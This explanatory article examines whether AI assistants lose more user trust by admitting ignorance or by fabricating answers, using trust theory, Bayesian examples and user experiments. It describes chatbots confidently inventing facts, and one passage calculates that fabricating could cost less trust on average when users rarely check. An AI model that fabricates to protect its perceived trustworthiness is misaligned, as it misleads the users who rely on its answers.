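# Does admitting ignorance or being caught fabricating cost an AI assistant more trust?

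## What an assistant can do when it does not know, and how trust is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which have learned from an enormous body of text which words are likely to follow which. People ask them about medicine, law, homework and family quarrels, and sometimes the assistant has no good basis for an answer. It can then say that it doesn't know, or it can produce something that sounds right but isn't. Either may reduce the user's trust. Psychologists, management scholars and computer scientists have measured both effects, mostly in separate experiments. Which one reduces trust more depends a good deal on what one means by trust and on whether anyone checks the answer.

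### Four responses to one question

Take an obscure factual question: in what year did the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai finish his doctoral dissertation? The answer is 2001. An assistant might respond with

- a correct answer: "2001."
- an abstention: "I don't know."
- a hedged answer: "I think it was 2002, but I'm not sure."
- a fabrication: "He completed it at Harvard in 2005."

The Harvard answer is based on a real example. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. DeepSeek placed the work at Harvard in 2005, Llama at MIT in 2007 and ChatGPT at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. Each gave a different, believable title, and none had the right title or year.

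An abstention is declining to answer because the assistant lacks the knowledge. A hedged answer commits to a claim but expresses doubt about it, so it can still be right or wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, reserves "I don't know" for cases where the model has no leading guess, and "I think" or "It might be" for cases where it has one with a decent chance of being wrong. It ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Models still aren't allowed to give up early under the Model Spec, and a model violates it by replying to a hard competition mathematics problem only that the problem is too hard for it.

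A fabrication is a specific, plausible and false answer given without adequate basis. Researchers more often call it a hallucination, or sometimes a confabulation, though the terms differ slightly in meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with details that shouldn't matter. For example, a model asked twice for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant once and a wrong one the next time. By that definition, an assistant that repeats a popular misconception from its training text makes a different kind of error, because its answer has some basis. A user can't tell the two kinds of error apart from a single answer. A fabrication doesn't require an intention to deceive, though users may still see one.

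Experimenters mostly use falsehoods created on purpose. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two language models write false counterparts to answers they had already verified, so that participants could see a true or a false reply to the same question. This is a fair way to study users, because they react to the reply they see, not to how it was produced.

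Abstention should also be distinguished from refusal on policy or safety grounds, where the assistant could answer but declines to. The literature doesn't use the two terms consistently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) counts any refusal to answer as abstention and lists three possible grounds: the question is unclear or unanswerable, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would conflict with human values. Nahar and colleagues, by contrast, use "refusal" for replies that cite a lack of information.

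A reply's wording also doesn't reliably show whether an assistant lacks the answer or is withholding it. Some of Nahar's participants saw only a statement that the assistant was unable to answer, which could as easily have come from a content filter. OpenAI instructs its models to reply as though they don't have hazardous information when a straight answer would reveal it. In OpenAI's example, a user tries to confirm a chemical weapon recipe, and the approved reply is that the assistant isn't aware of any such application. OpenAI calls this a lie of omission. Whether a reply is an abstention therefore depends on the reason behind it, which the user generally has to take on trust.

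### How a language model comes to produce fluent falsehoods

In the first stage of its training, a language model learns to imitate text. Models rarely misspell, because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly. A stranger's birthday can't be worked out from patterns, so a model that saw the date once or never has little basis for an answer. But it has learned that a question about a birthday gets a date, so it gives one. When Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's own birthday, and requested an answer only if the model knew it, three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since he was born in the autumn. They also showed that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from this first stage should give false answers on roughly a fifth of birthdays or more. Later training lowers the rate but doesn't eliminate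 false answers, partly because the usual tests reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report that the problem persists in state-of-the-art models. False answers are not inevitable, however, because a model can always abstain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out.

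### The two futures of a false answer

After an assistant fabricates an answer, the user may find out that it is false, which makes it an exposed fabrication, or she may go on believing it.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that an assistant's errors measurably reduced trust only when participants learned the correct answers. Participants answered two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant before answering again. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for either the right or the wrong option. A trial group got 47% of the questions right, about the same as guessing, so participants had little means of catching a bad argument by themselves. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation trusted assistants with a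 good record 67% of the time and assistants with a bad record 21% of the time. When participants weren't told the answers, an assistant that had been wrong every time still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had been right every time. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

An abstention has no such fork in its path. The user sees it at once, and whatever it costs, it costs then. There is some reason to expect that admitting doubt costs less than being caught out. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of confidence indicators for chatbots, people found low stated confidence with a correct answer confusing but acceptable, while high confidence with a wrong answer struck them as a serious failure that would put them off using the system again. (They were imagining these cases, not living through them, and a doubtful right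 answer is still more than an abstention provides.)

Admitting ignorance always loses some trust, though probably not much, while fabricating loses more but only if the user finds out. The average loss from fabricating therefore depends on the checking rate, the probability that a user finds out whether a given answer was right. Suppose an exposed fabrication did ten times the damage of an abstention. If users checked one answer in twenty, the assistant would still lose less trust on average by fabricating. It would also leave nineteen users in twenty believing something false, a harm that no measure of trust captures.

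### What it means to trust something

The most useful definition of trust for this purpose comes from workplace research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, based on a positive expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting. This willingness does not depend on whether that person can monitor or control the other party.

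Vulnerable means having something to lose. A person who asks an assistant for a film's release date risks almost nothing, while a person who asks how much of a medicine to give a child risks a lot. The definition also makes trust the willingness to take a risk, not the act of taking it. This matters for measurement because behavior can look like trust without being trust. For example, an employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal. Trust also requires more than predictability. If a boss always punishes the bearer of bad news, employees can predict her reaction, and so they avoid bringing her bad news.

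Mayer and colleagues then ask what makes one party seem worth trusting, and settle on three characteristics.

Ability is skill within a particular domain. Someone may deserve trust with a technical analysis but none with an important customer. Many other writers call this competence, and the two words are nearly interchangeable as long as one remembers that competence at one task doesn't carry over to another.

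Benevolence is how much the trusted party wants to do good for the person trusting them, apart from any profit motive. The standard example is a mentor who helps a protégé without being required to or rewarded for it.

Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable. Someone who always puts profit above everything else is consistent, but most people wouldn't see them as having integrity. People judge integrity partly by whether someone has acted consistently in the past and whether their actions match their words.

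These three can vary separately. A mentor may be honest but know too little to help, or be able and honest but feel no attachment to the junior colleague who is wondering whether to confess a mistake. A well-meaning mentor who doesn't understand the company can harm a colleague's career. A perceived lack of any one of the three can undermine trust, though Mayer and colleagues left open how low each can fall before trust is lost. They add that people differ in their general propensity to trust, which has the most influence before they have evidence about the other party.

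This account of trust may not apply to machines, because it defines the trusted party as one the truster perceives as acting with volition. *Human-centric Literature on Trust for SfTI Veracity Spearhead* (Blincoe, Luczak-Roesch and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on trust in technology, cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's view that nobody has a relationship of trust with a computer. When a computer fails, users can seek compensation only from the people or organisations that supplied it. His view seems right about responsibility but less decisive about psychology. Ability applies easily to software. As for the other qualities, people do answer when researchers ask them whether an AI system is honest, and their answers may predict something even if the question is philosophically shaky.

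A questionnaire about trust in an AI system can end up measuring trust in the company that developed it. One in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), adapted from an older instrument, has questions about whether the AI system itself is competent and honest. Its question about benevolence, however, is whether someone developed the system to act in the user's best interest. This roughly matches Shneiderman's view that the object of trust is the company.

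### Four things that studies measure

Studies in this field report effects on "trust" after measuring quite different things.

The narrowest measure of trust is satisfaction with a single answer. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people 18 replies each and asked after every reply how satisfied they were, on a scale from 1 to 5. When a reply gave an answer, they also asked how accurate it seemed. Participants rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones, but were more satisfied with false answers than with abstentions. OpenAI's ranking puts abstentions above false answers. People seem to like getting an answer, so their satisfaction reflects more than whether they believe it.

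At the end of the session, the same participants rated the assistant as a whole on 12 adjectives, from "likable" and "friendly" to "competent", "trustworthy" and "useful", and said whether they intended to use it in future. The 13 ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into one score. This is statistically reasonable, but the score can't show whether someone found the assistant pleasant or reliable.

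Trusting beliefs are what a person believes about another's competence and integrity. Questionnaires like the one in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* measure these beliefs with separate items. Other items in the same questionnaire measure whether people would feel comfortable acting on what the system tells them. These come closest to Mayer's definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, though people risk much less by agreeing with a statement than by acting on the system's answer.

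Reliance means acting on an assistant's answer, whether or not one claims to trust it. Researchers usually measure it by letting people decide, showing them the assistant's advice, and seeing whether they change their minds, as Jones's participants did. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) adapted this method to study abstention. Over six tasks, one group used an assistant that sometimes withheld its advice, while the other group got advice every time. The researchers then counted how often each group accepted advice on two further tasks. More reliance isn't automatically better. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish over-reliance, accepting advice that is wrong, from under-reliance, rejecting advice that is right. A raw acceptance rate doesn't show how often either occurs. Trust questionnaires don't solve this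 problem. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such questionnaires, warns that a trust score alone, high or low, can't establish good judgement.

One person can easily score high on one of these measures and low on another. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) would score low on trusting beliefs about AI and high on reliance. They thought AI was terrible at mathematics but relied on it anyway, because they had nobody else to ask when they got stuck at two in the morning. They had more faith in their human teachers but often avoided them for fear of looking foolish.

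Users may also trust an assistant more for admitting ignorance but stop using it. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes an assistant for policy and development research that says "I don't know" when its sources don't support an answer. Some users saw this as a safeguard against fabrication, and one called it very useful. Another said he would use Google instead if it kept happening. One person could plausibly hold both opinions. A questionnaire about honesty would then show that abstaining had earned his trust, even though a log of his visits showed that he had stopped using the assistant.

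## What ignorance and fabrication each reveal about a source

When an assistant can't answer a question, the user can learn something from its reply about how much it knows and about what it does when it doesn't know. That may be why AVA's users could value its admissions of ignorance and still think of going to Google. Probability theory can separate these two inferences, and psychologists have tested whether people make them.

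The willingness to admit ignorance instead of making something up is a form of candor, and so one part of integrity.

### Learning from a single reply

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The new odds on one hypothesis against another are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true.

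odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Psychologists call evidence diagnostic when this ratio is far from 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence doesn't help in choosing between the hypotheses, however striking it is.

Suppose an assistant doesn't know the answer to one question in five and answers the rest correctly. A careful assistant abstains on 90% of the questions it can't answer and fabricates answers to the other 10%. A bluffing assistant abstains on 10% and fabricates on 90%. The user initially thinks she is equally likely to have either kind.

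She asks a question, and the assistant says it doesn't know. A careful assistant would say this on 18% of all questions (90% of a fifth), and a bluffing one on only 2%. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds that the assistant is careful rise from 1:1 to 9:1, and she should now be 90% sure that it is. If the assistant had instead given an answer that she later found to be made up, the percentages would be 2% for a careful assistant and 18% for a bluffing one. The ratio would be 1/9, and her confidence that the assistant is careful should fall to 10%.

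A user wants to know whether to believe the assistant's next answer. Over 100 questions, a careful assistant gives 80 right answers and 2 false ones and admits ignorance on the other 18, so 98% of its answers are right. A bluffing assistant gives 80 right answers and 18 false ones and admits ignorance on only 2, so 82% of its answers are right. If she thinks she is equally likely to have either one, she should expect 89% of its answers to be right. Seeing it admit ignorance once raises this to 96%, while catching it in one fabrication lowers it to 83%.

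Finding that an answer is correct doesn't help her learn what the assistant does when it is stuck, even if she verifies a hundred of them, because both kinds of assistant give equally many correct answers. An unchecked answer is slight evidence that the assistant is bluffing, because a bluffing assistant answers 98% of questions and a careful one only 82%. If she asks twenty questions and never hears "I don't know", she should be about 97% sure that she has a bluffer, even without checking any answers.

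That conclusion depends on her knowing that a fifth of her questions should be too hard for the assistant. Otherwise, an assistant that never abstains might just know a lot. Suppose instead that the assistant lacks the answer to either 10% or 40% of questions, with equal probability, and that this is independent of whether it is careful or bluffing. Abstentions and fabrications both happen only when the assistant lacks the answer, so each is four times as likely from an assistant that lacks 40% of the answers.

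| Probability that... | At the start | After one abstention | After one exposed fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| the assistant is careful | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| it lacks 40% of answers, not 10% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| the next reply is a right answer | 75% | 66% | 66% |
| the next reply is a false answer | 13% | 6% | 28% |
| the next answer, if it gives one, is right | 86% | 92% | 70% |

After either an abstention or a fabrication, the user's chance of getting a right answer to her next question drops by the same nine points, because both are equally strong evidence that the assistant lacks knowledge. Only the fabrication is also evidence that it lacks candor. When the assistant next fails to give her a right answer, it will usually say "I don't know" again if it abstained before, or state another falsehood if it fabricated. A user who goes elsewhere after an abstention therefore isn't being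 irrational, since the assistant is now less likely to have what she needs, even though she has more reason to believe what it does tell her.

How much she should learn depends on how differently the two kinds of assistant behave. If careful assistants abstained on 55% of hard questions and bluffing ones on 45%, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.2, and a single abstention would hardly matter. This reasoning also applies only if she believes the assistant abstained because it lacked the answer, rather than because of a content filter.

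### The humility heuristic

*The Humility Heuristic*, by the philosopher Mattias Skipper, defends the rule of thumb that people worth trusting admit to what they don't know. This example is one case of that rule, which Skipper also states in an exact form.

P(p | Tp & Hq) > P(p | Tp)

A listener should be more confident in any claim an adviser asserts outright if the adviser has admitted not knowing whether some other claim is true. This rule doesn't specify how much more confident, but it applies again to each further admission, so each one should add at least a little confidence.

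The argument for it is easiest to follow by asking how likely an assertion is to be false. By Bayes' rule,

P(not-p | Tp) = P(Tp | not-p) × P(not-p) ÷ P(Tp)

Now suppose the listener learns that the adviser has admitted to not knowing q. The probability on the left must fall if three conditions hold:

- The admission makes the adviser less likely to assert p in the case where p is false.
- The admission isn't itself evidence against p.
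- The admission doesn't make the adviser less likely to assert p.

Given these, one of the terms being multiplied gets smaller, the other doesn't grow, and the term they are divided by doesn't shrink. (Skipper's own proof takes a few more steps to the same result.)

The argument depends mostly on the claim that an admission of ignorance makes false assertions less likely. In Skipper's example, a journalist at a press conference asks a foreign minister whether a certain country has weapons of mass destruction, and she says that her government doesn't know enough to answer. He then asks whether a policy would have a certain effect, and she says yes. Her first reply makes it at least slightly less likely that she is lying or bullshitting throughout, so he has a bit more reason to believe her about the policy.

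Skipper doesn't think any of the conditions always holds. A friend who loves nineteenth-century technology might admit that he can't name the president of Switzerland but still bluff about who invented the light bulb, because only ignorance about light bulbs would embarrass him. A pupil who has to admit that he can't translate a French sentence hasn't shown that he would be honest if he had a choice. Sometimes the admission is itself evidence about the claim. If a colleague would surely have known about a memo had the meeting been cancelled, her not knowing of one is a reason to think the meeting is still on.

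The most important exception for AI assistants is admitting ignorance on an easy question. Suppose a friend names Paris as France's capital but admits that he can't name Italy's. Hardly anyone knows one and not the other, so the admission should make a listener suspect that he is confused, or not serious, about France as well. Similarly, an assistant that abstains on an elementary question may give its user good reason to doubt its other answers in the same area. The worked example excluded this case by assuming that the assistant's gaps are unrelated.

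That example also breaks one of Skipper's conditions. An assistant that has abstained once is probably the careful kind, so it is less likely to answer the next question (84% instead of 90%). The heuristic still works because all the answers lost this way are false. Skipper similarly says in a footnote that a general reluctance to assert things doesn't undermine the rule, as long as it doesn't make the remaining assertions less reliable.

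Skipper answers three worries about the rule. One is that trustworthiness varies by subject, so a physics professor who admits to not knowing whether the universe is flat or curved may not have earned more trust about child development. Skipper replies that her admission is still weak evidence of a general aversion to saying false things, but he grants that the effect is probably small when the subjects are far apart. This seems right, and it suggests that an assistant's "I don't know" about tax law should reassure people mostly about its other answers on tax law.

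Skipper points out that the rule doesn't cover hedged claims, such as "I suspect he did it, but I don't know for sure", because they contain no outright assertion. This answers another worry, that the rule seems to favor hedged claims over plain ones because they look like assertions combined with admissions of ignorance. A listener should believe "I suspect he did it" less than "he did it", however modest she thinks the speaker is.

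The hardest worry for Skipper is that people can feign humility. A corrupt politician who wants to help the oil industry might profess ignorance about the effects of free education on public health, so that voters trust what he says about fossil fuels and the climate. If voters suspect the trick, the admission stops being evidence and the rule no longer applies. Otherwise they are fooled, and Skipper concedes that they have no obvious way to protect themselves. He responds that other good rules share this weakness. For example, it is sensible to trust an expert whom other experts praise, even though somebody could bribe them to praise him.

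This is a reasonable defense of using the rule, but how well it works depends on how easy and how common the trick is. A bluffer who says "I don't know" whenever nothing is at stake pushes the likelihood ratio of an abstention toward 1. An exposed fabrication doesn't have this problem, because nobody gains trust by getting caught. A user therefore has more reason to second-guess an abstention as evidence than an exposed fabrication.

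Skipper expects many readers to find his rule intuitive, but it may not be what comes to mind when people think about expertise. Researchers writing in Scientific American reported that only a small portion of their respondents linked being an expert with intellectual humility. Experiments on abstaining assistants directly address the separate question of whether users of language models draw the favorable inference.

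### Why one lie outweighs many honest answers

In the worked example, an abstention and a fabrication were equally strong evidence in opposite directions. People don't usually weigh good and bad behavior equally, and which they weigh more heavily depends on the trait they are judging.

The social psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer (1979) explained this with schemas, which are rough assumptions about what each kind of person is able or likely to do. For skill, people assume that someone can perform below their ability but not above it. A strong chess player may lose to a weak one because she is tired, bored or letting a child win, but a weak player can't produce a brilliant game by trying harder. People therefore see one success as proof of skill, but they don't conclude from one failure that someone lacks it.

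People make the opposite assumption about honesty. Dishonest people tell the truth most of the time, since lying about everything would be pointless and would soon give them away. But people don't expect an honest person to embezzle, even occasionally. One dishonest act is therefore strong evidence about someone's character, while an honest act is weak evidence because a dishonest person could easily have done the same.

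John Skowronski and Donal Carlston (1987) put this in more general terms. They treated each thing a person does as a cue that observers use to sort the person into a category, such as honest or dishonest. Observers give a cue more weight the more diagnostic they think it is. People believe that clever people sometimes do stupid things and that dishonest people often do honest things. Skowronski and Carlston found, as these beliefs would predict, that good performances dominate judgements of ability and bad acts dominate judgements of honesty. On this account, observers apply something close to Bayes' rule, with likelihoods taken from their beliefs about people, rather than having a general tendency to dwell on the negative.

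Changing the numbers in the worked example can account for this. Suppose a careful assistant fabricates on 1% of hard questions, a bluffing one fabricates on 70%, and each abstains on the rest. An abstention has a likelihood ratio of 3.3, which moves a user from 50% to 77% confidence that the assistant is careful. A fabrication has a ratio of 1/70, which moves her from 50% to about 1%. If she catches one fabrication, the assistant would have to abstain four times to bring her back to at least even odds.

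An abstention shows a lack of knowledge, so under the schema for skill it shouldn't reduce trust much, unless any competent source could answer the question. A fabrication also shows a lack of knowledge, and a user who sees only that may forgive it as she would forgive a chess player's bad day. But if she sees the assistant as pretending to know, she will apply the schema for honesty, and her trust should fall much further. Researchers on trust repair have used the same asymmetry to predict when an apology will work better than a denial.

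An unchecked fabrication may even increase trust in an assistant. A specific, fluent answer to an obscure question looks like a success to a user who doesn't know it is false, and people take successes as proof of skill.

### Children and the adult who could not name a ball

Some of the clearest evidence that people treat ignorance and error differently comes from preschool children. Tamar Kushnir and Melissa Koenig (2017) showed three- and four-year-olds either an adult who said she didn't know the names of familiar objects or one who named them wrongly. Psychologists writing in The Conversation described what appears to be the same experiment, in which the objects were a ball, a book and a cup, and the inaccurate adult confidently called the ball "a shoe". Children were willing to keep learning from the ignorant adult, including more words, but not from the inaccurate one. They wouldn't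 even trust the inaccurate adult to tell them where a toy was hidden, although they knew she could help them find it.

This is remarkable tolerance for someone who doesn't know the word "ball". By Skipper's reasoning about capital cities, not knowing such a basic word should count against everything else she says about words.

Perhaps the children had nobody better to ask. In earlier experiments, children who chose between two informants were less forgiving. *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) found that four-year-olds sought and accepted names for new objects from a previously accurate speaker rather than an inaccurate one and, as its title indicates, that children also mistrusted ignorant speakers.

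In *Preschoolers' Evaluations of Ignorant Agents are Situation-Specific*, Varhol, Kushnir and Koenig (2019) tested what children think of ignorance when the alternative isn't an obviously better source. They paired an adult who didn't know what objects were called with a neutral adult, who had only looked up briefly from her phone to say things like "Hi" and "Good morning". The 41 children, about four years old on average, then chose whom to ask about new objects and whose claims to accept. For questions about an object's name, they picked the ignorant adult 0.63 times out of 2 on average, where random choice would give 1. For questions about what an object was for, they asked her 0.93 times and accepted her claim 1.02 times, so her ignorance of names made no detectable difference there.

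The avoidance was also milder than it sounds, because the children often declined to believe the ignorant adult without preferring the neutral one. Varhol and colleagues gave a score of zero to children who said they didn't know whom to believe, or who made up a name of their own, and these replies were about as common as choosing the neutral adult's name.

The children didn't reward her for candor either. They gave her about half of their stickers, 54% believed her about where a toy was hidden, and 56% thought she knew more than the other adult. None of these results differs reliably from chance. So the children held her ignorance against her only on the subject of words, and there is no sign that they inferred she was honest. Kushnir and Koenig's results can be explained without that inference. An adult who says "I don't know" has said nothing false about the ball, so a child who only keeps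 track of false statements would go on trusting her.

Older children seem to have the same limitation. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, Tenney, Small and colleagues (2011) ran four experiments on how people judge informants. Adults and children aged five and six paid attention to whether an informant was confident and whether she was right. Only the adults paid attention to calibration, meaning how well her confidence predicted whether she was right, and they judged badly calibrated informants less favorably.

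### Confident people who turn out to be wrong

Adults find a confident speaker more credible than an unconfident one until she turns out to be wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which people judged the testimony of witnesses. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, participants at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. They then learned that both witnesses had made an equally large mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, though only the confident witness had been sure about it. After that, participants found the unconfident witness more credible.

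In two further experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy by itself explained whom people believed. Their trust depended on whether the witness had been justified in her belief. By that standard, people will probably judge a fabricating assistant harshly, because a fabrication by definition has no adequate basis, whereas a witness who misremembers may have had good grounds for her confidence.

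Exposure doesn't always have this effect. In three studies from 2013, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore found that people who acted confident gained status in a group and kept it when the others saw objective evidence of their ability. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, suspected that the results conflicted because people had expressed confidence differently. The witnesses had said how sure they were, while the people in the 2013 studies had mostly shown confidence through posture and tone of voice, which are harder to blame someone for.

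They tested this by having 444 people choose between two candidates as a partner for a game of guessing emotions from photographs of faces. Participants had a chance of winning $50 that depended on their own score and their partner's. Some participants read a statement from each candidate. One said he had done better than the vast majority in a practice round, and the other said he had probably scored below average. Other participants watched short videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds. One sprawled across the neighboring chairs and spoke firmly, while the other was hunched and quiet. Participants rated how much they wanted each partner on a scale from 1 to 6, learned that both had scored below average, and rated them again.

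In both versions, about two thirds of participants initially chose the confident man. After the scores came out, his rating in the version with the written boast fell from 4.39 to 2.80, and 60% of participants now preferred the cautious man. In the video version, the confident man's rating also fell, but he stayed ahead, and 67% still preferred him.

The cautious man, who had written that he probably did badly, was rated 3.19 both before and after the scores came out. Participants had already taken his weakness into account, so they learned nothing new from the bad score. Similarly, an assistant that abstains loses trust as soon as it shows its ignorance. The cautious man had started 1.2 points behind, though, and was only 0.4 points ahead once the scores were out.

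The pattern held with female candidates. It also held with 256 students, half of whom read the written statements and half of whom met the candidates in person, before all of them learned that both men had performed about average. To test whether people find a confident manner so attractive that they forgive it anything, Tenney and colleagues showed 536 people the same silent-acting videos of two men using a tablet, one nodding and moving fluidly, the other hesitating. Half of the participants believed that the men were doing the practice round, and half that they were rating products online. Both groups then learned that the men had scored below average at guessing emotions. Among those who thought they had watched the men rate products, 63% still chose the confident man. Among those who thought they had watched the practice round, his advantage disappeared, and 53% chose the cautious man,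 not statistically different from an even split.

So people did not penalize a confident manner when they could not tie it to a particular claim. A separate experiment with 462 people supports this explanation. Both candidates responded to their poor scores by denying they had ever been confident. Participants rated the confident man's believability at 3.63 out of 6 if he had only looked confident, and at 2.33 if he had expressed his confidence in writing.

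These participants were judging people, and the candidates were assessing their own performance instead of answering factual questions. Still, an assistant's fabrication is more like the written boast than the sprawling posture. It is a specific title, date or dose in text that stays on the screen, so a user who looks it up can see which claim was wrong. An assistant's polished, assured style is harder to tie to any one claim. If it works as the men's body language did, users may still find it impressive after catching a mistake.

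## How users react when an assistant declines to answer

In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants liked abstentions much less than fabrications, but they thought no worse of an assistant that sometimes abstained than of one that always answered. Whether abstaining reduces trust therefore depends largely on whether one measures trust by how much people like the responses or by what they think of the assistant.

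### Abstentions against fabrications that nobody has exposed

The 599 participants, all US adults, believed they were in a study of how well people judge the accuracy of AI-written text. Each saw a question, clicked an arrow and watched a reply appear as though a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had collected the replies four months earlier. Participants rated the 18 replies one at a time, as each appeared.

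Of the five groups, one saw no abstentions, two groups saw two each, and the other two saw four each. In every group, half of the remaining replies were true and half were false. Some participants saw only "I'm unable to answer that question" or a near-identical sentence. Others also saw a reason, either that the assistant couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

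The researchers didn't tell participants until the session was over that they had planted false answers, or which ones were false. One question was whether American lawyers may lie on a client's behalf. The true answer was that strict ethical rules forbid it, and the false one was that lawyers can sometimes bend the truth to protect a client. Participants might suspect the false answer, but nobody confirmed their suspicion during the session. The experiment therefore compares abstentions with fabrications that users at most suspect, and it can't show how people react to an exposed fabrication.

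These are the average ratings, all on scales from 1 to 5:

| Abstentions among 18 replies | Satisfaction: true answers | Satisfaction: false answers | Satisfaction: abstentions | Accuracy: true answers | Accuracy: false answers | Overall opinion of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 | 3.35 |
| Two, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 | 3.30 |
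| Two, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 | 3.32 |
| Four, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 | 3.21 |
| Four, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 | 3.22 |

Unexplained abstentions scored barely above the lowest possible rating, while fabrications scored in the middle of the scale. Abstentions that gave a reason were rare and scored better than the others, but still more than a full point below fabrications.

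Nahar and colleagues' results suggest that a fabrication leaves people more satisfied than an abstention as long as nobody tells them it is false. The researchers also conclude that people may prefer an answer to an abstention even when they recognize that the answer is less accurate. That is probably true of some participants, but the averages don't establish it. The fabrications scored about 3.1 for accuracy, so the typical participant at most doubted them. The averages would be the same if some people believed a falsehood and were happy with it, while others saw through it and disliked it as much as an abstention.

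Participants marked down the abstentions themselves, but their dissatisfaction didn't spread to the rest of the session. Those who saw two explained abstentions rated the 18 replies they received 3.21 on average, compared with 3.38 in the group that always got an answer. Replacing two of 18 replies that average 3.38 with replies rated 1.91 would lower the average by almost exactly this amount.

That comparison also makes abstaining look a little worse than it should. The abstentions in the experiment replaced true and false answers equally, whereas a well-designed assistant would abstain mostly when it would otherwise have been wrong. Since people were already less satisfied with false answers, such an assistant would lose less satisfaction by abstaining. It would still lose about 1.1 points for each rare abstention with a reason and 1.8 for each without one.

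### Opinion of the assistant as a whole

Participants' overall ratings of the assistant at the end of the session differed so little between the five groups that chance could easily explain the differences. On a five-point scale, the assistant that always answered scored 0.09 points higher than the average of the other four (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28). Abstaining could still lower ratings slightly, but given these results, a loss of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely.

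People can rate a reply at 1.2 without holding it against the assistant. One likely reason is that even the groups with the most abstentions got an answer 14 times out of 18, and people may judge an assistant mainly by what it usually does. Each participant also saw only one assistant, so nobody had a more forthcoming one to compare it with. The experiment tested no abstention rate above 22%, and an assistant that abstained on half of all questions might well fare worse.

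Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, found much the same in an earlier, smaller experiment. Their 108 participants read phrases from people's descriptions of a product they wanted, and decided whether each phrase was about a laptop or a jacket. Software whose output the researchers controlled suggested labels. It was always right on the twenty clear phrases. The other ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", which 63% of an earlier group of annotators couldn't place. On these ten, the software suggested the right label to one group and the wrong label to another. For a third group it made no suggestion, and the researchers had explained beforehand that it sometimes couldn't reach a decision.

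| Software's suggestion on ambiguous phrases | Users' own accuracy on those phrases | Rated competence (1–7) | Rated trustworthiness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 76% | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| None | 69% | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Wrong | 42% | 5.75 | 5.88 |

Wrong suggestions hurt accuracy much more than right suggestions helped. People who got no suggestions chose the right label 69% of the time, and those who got wrong suggestions did worse than a coin toss. Those who got right suggestions scored 76%, but that improvement could be due to chance. Yet 56% of the people who got wrong suggestions said that the software hadn't influenced their decisions.

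None of the differences in rated competence or trustworthiness is statistically reliable. Papenmeier and colleagues infer that a system can abstain without hurting its credibility. This experiment is better suited than Nahar's to support a claim about trust, because it measured competence and trustworthiness separately instead of blending them with likability. But participants also gave roughly full marks for trustworthiness to software that had misled them on a third of the phrases, so the ratings might also miss a modest loss of trust from abstaining. Each group also had only about 36 people, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of half a point.

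Still, the two experiments used different tasks and different kinds of abstention, and neither found that abstaining lowered people's opinion of the system.

### Why the other answers gained no credibility

The Bayesian argument implies that an assistant that admits ignorance should become more believable when it does answer. Nahar and colleagues looked for this effect and didn't find it. Participants rated the accuracy of true answers at 3.98 when the assistant never abstained and between 3.86 and 3.92 when it did, a difference that could be due to chance. Ratings of false answers didn't rise either.

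Participants also guessed, on a scale from 0 to 100%, how confident the assistant was in each reply. They guessed about 30% for abstentions and about 46 points higher for answers, so they took an abstention as a sign of doubt about that question. But they didn't think an assistant that sometimes abstained was any more confident in the answers it did give. Nahar and colleagues take this to mean that users don't see abstaining as a sign that an assistant has a stricter standard for answering.

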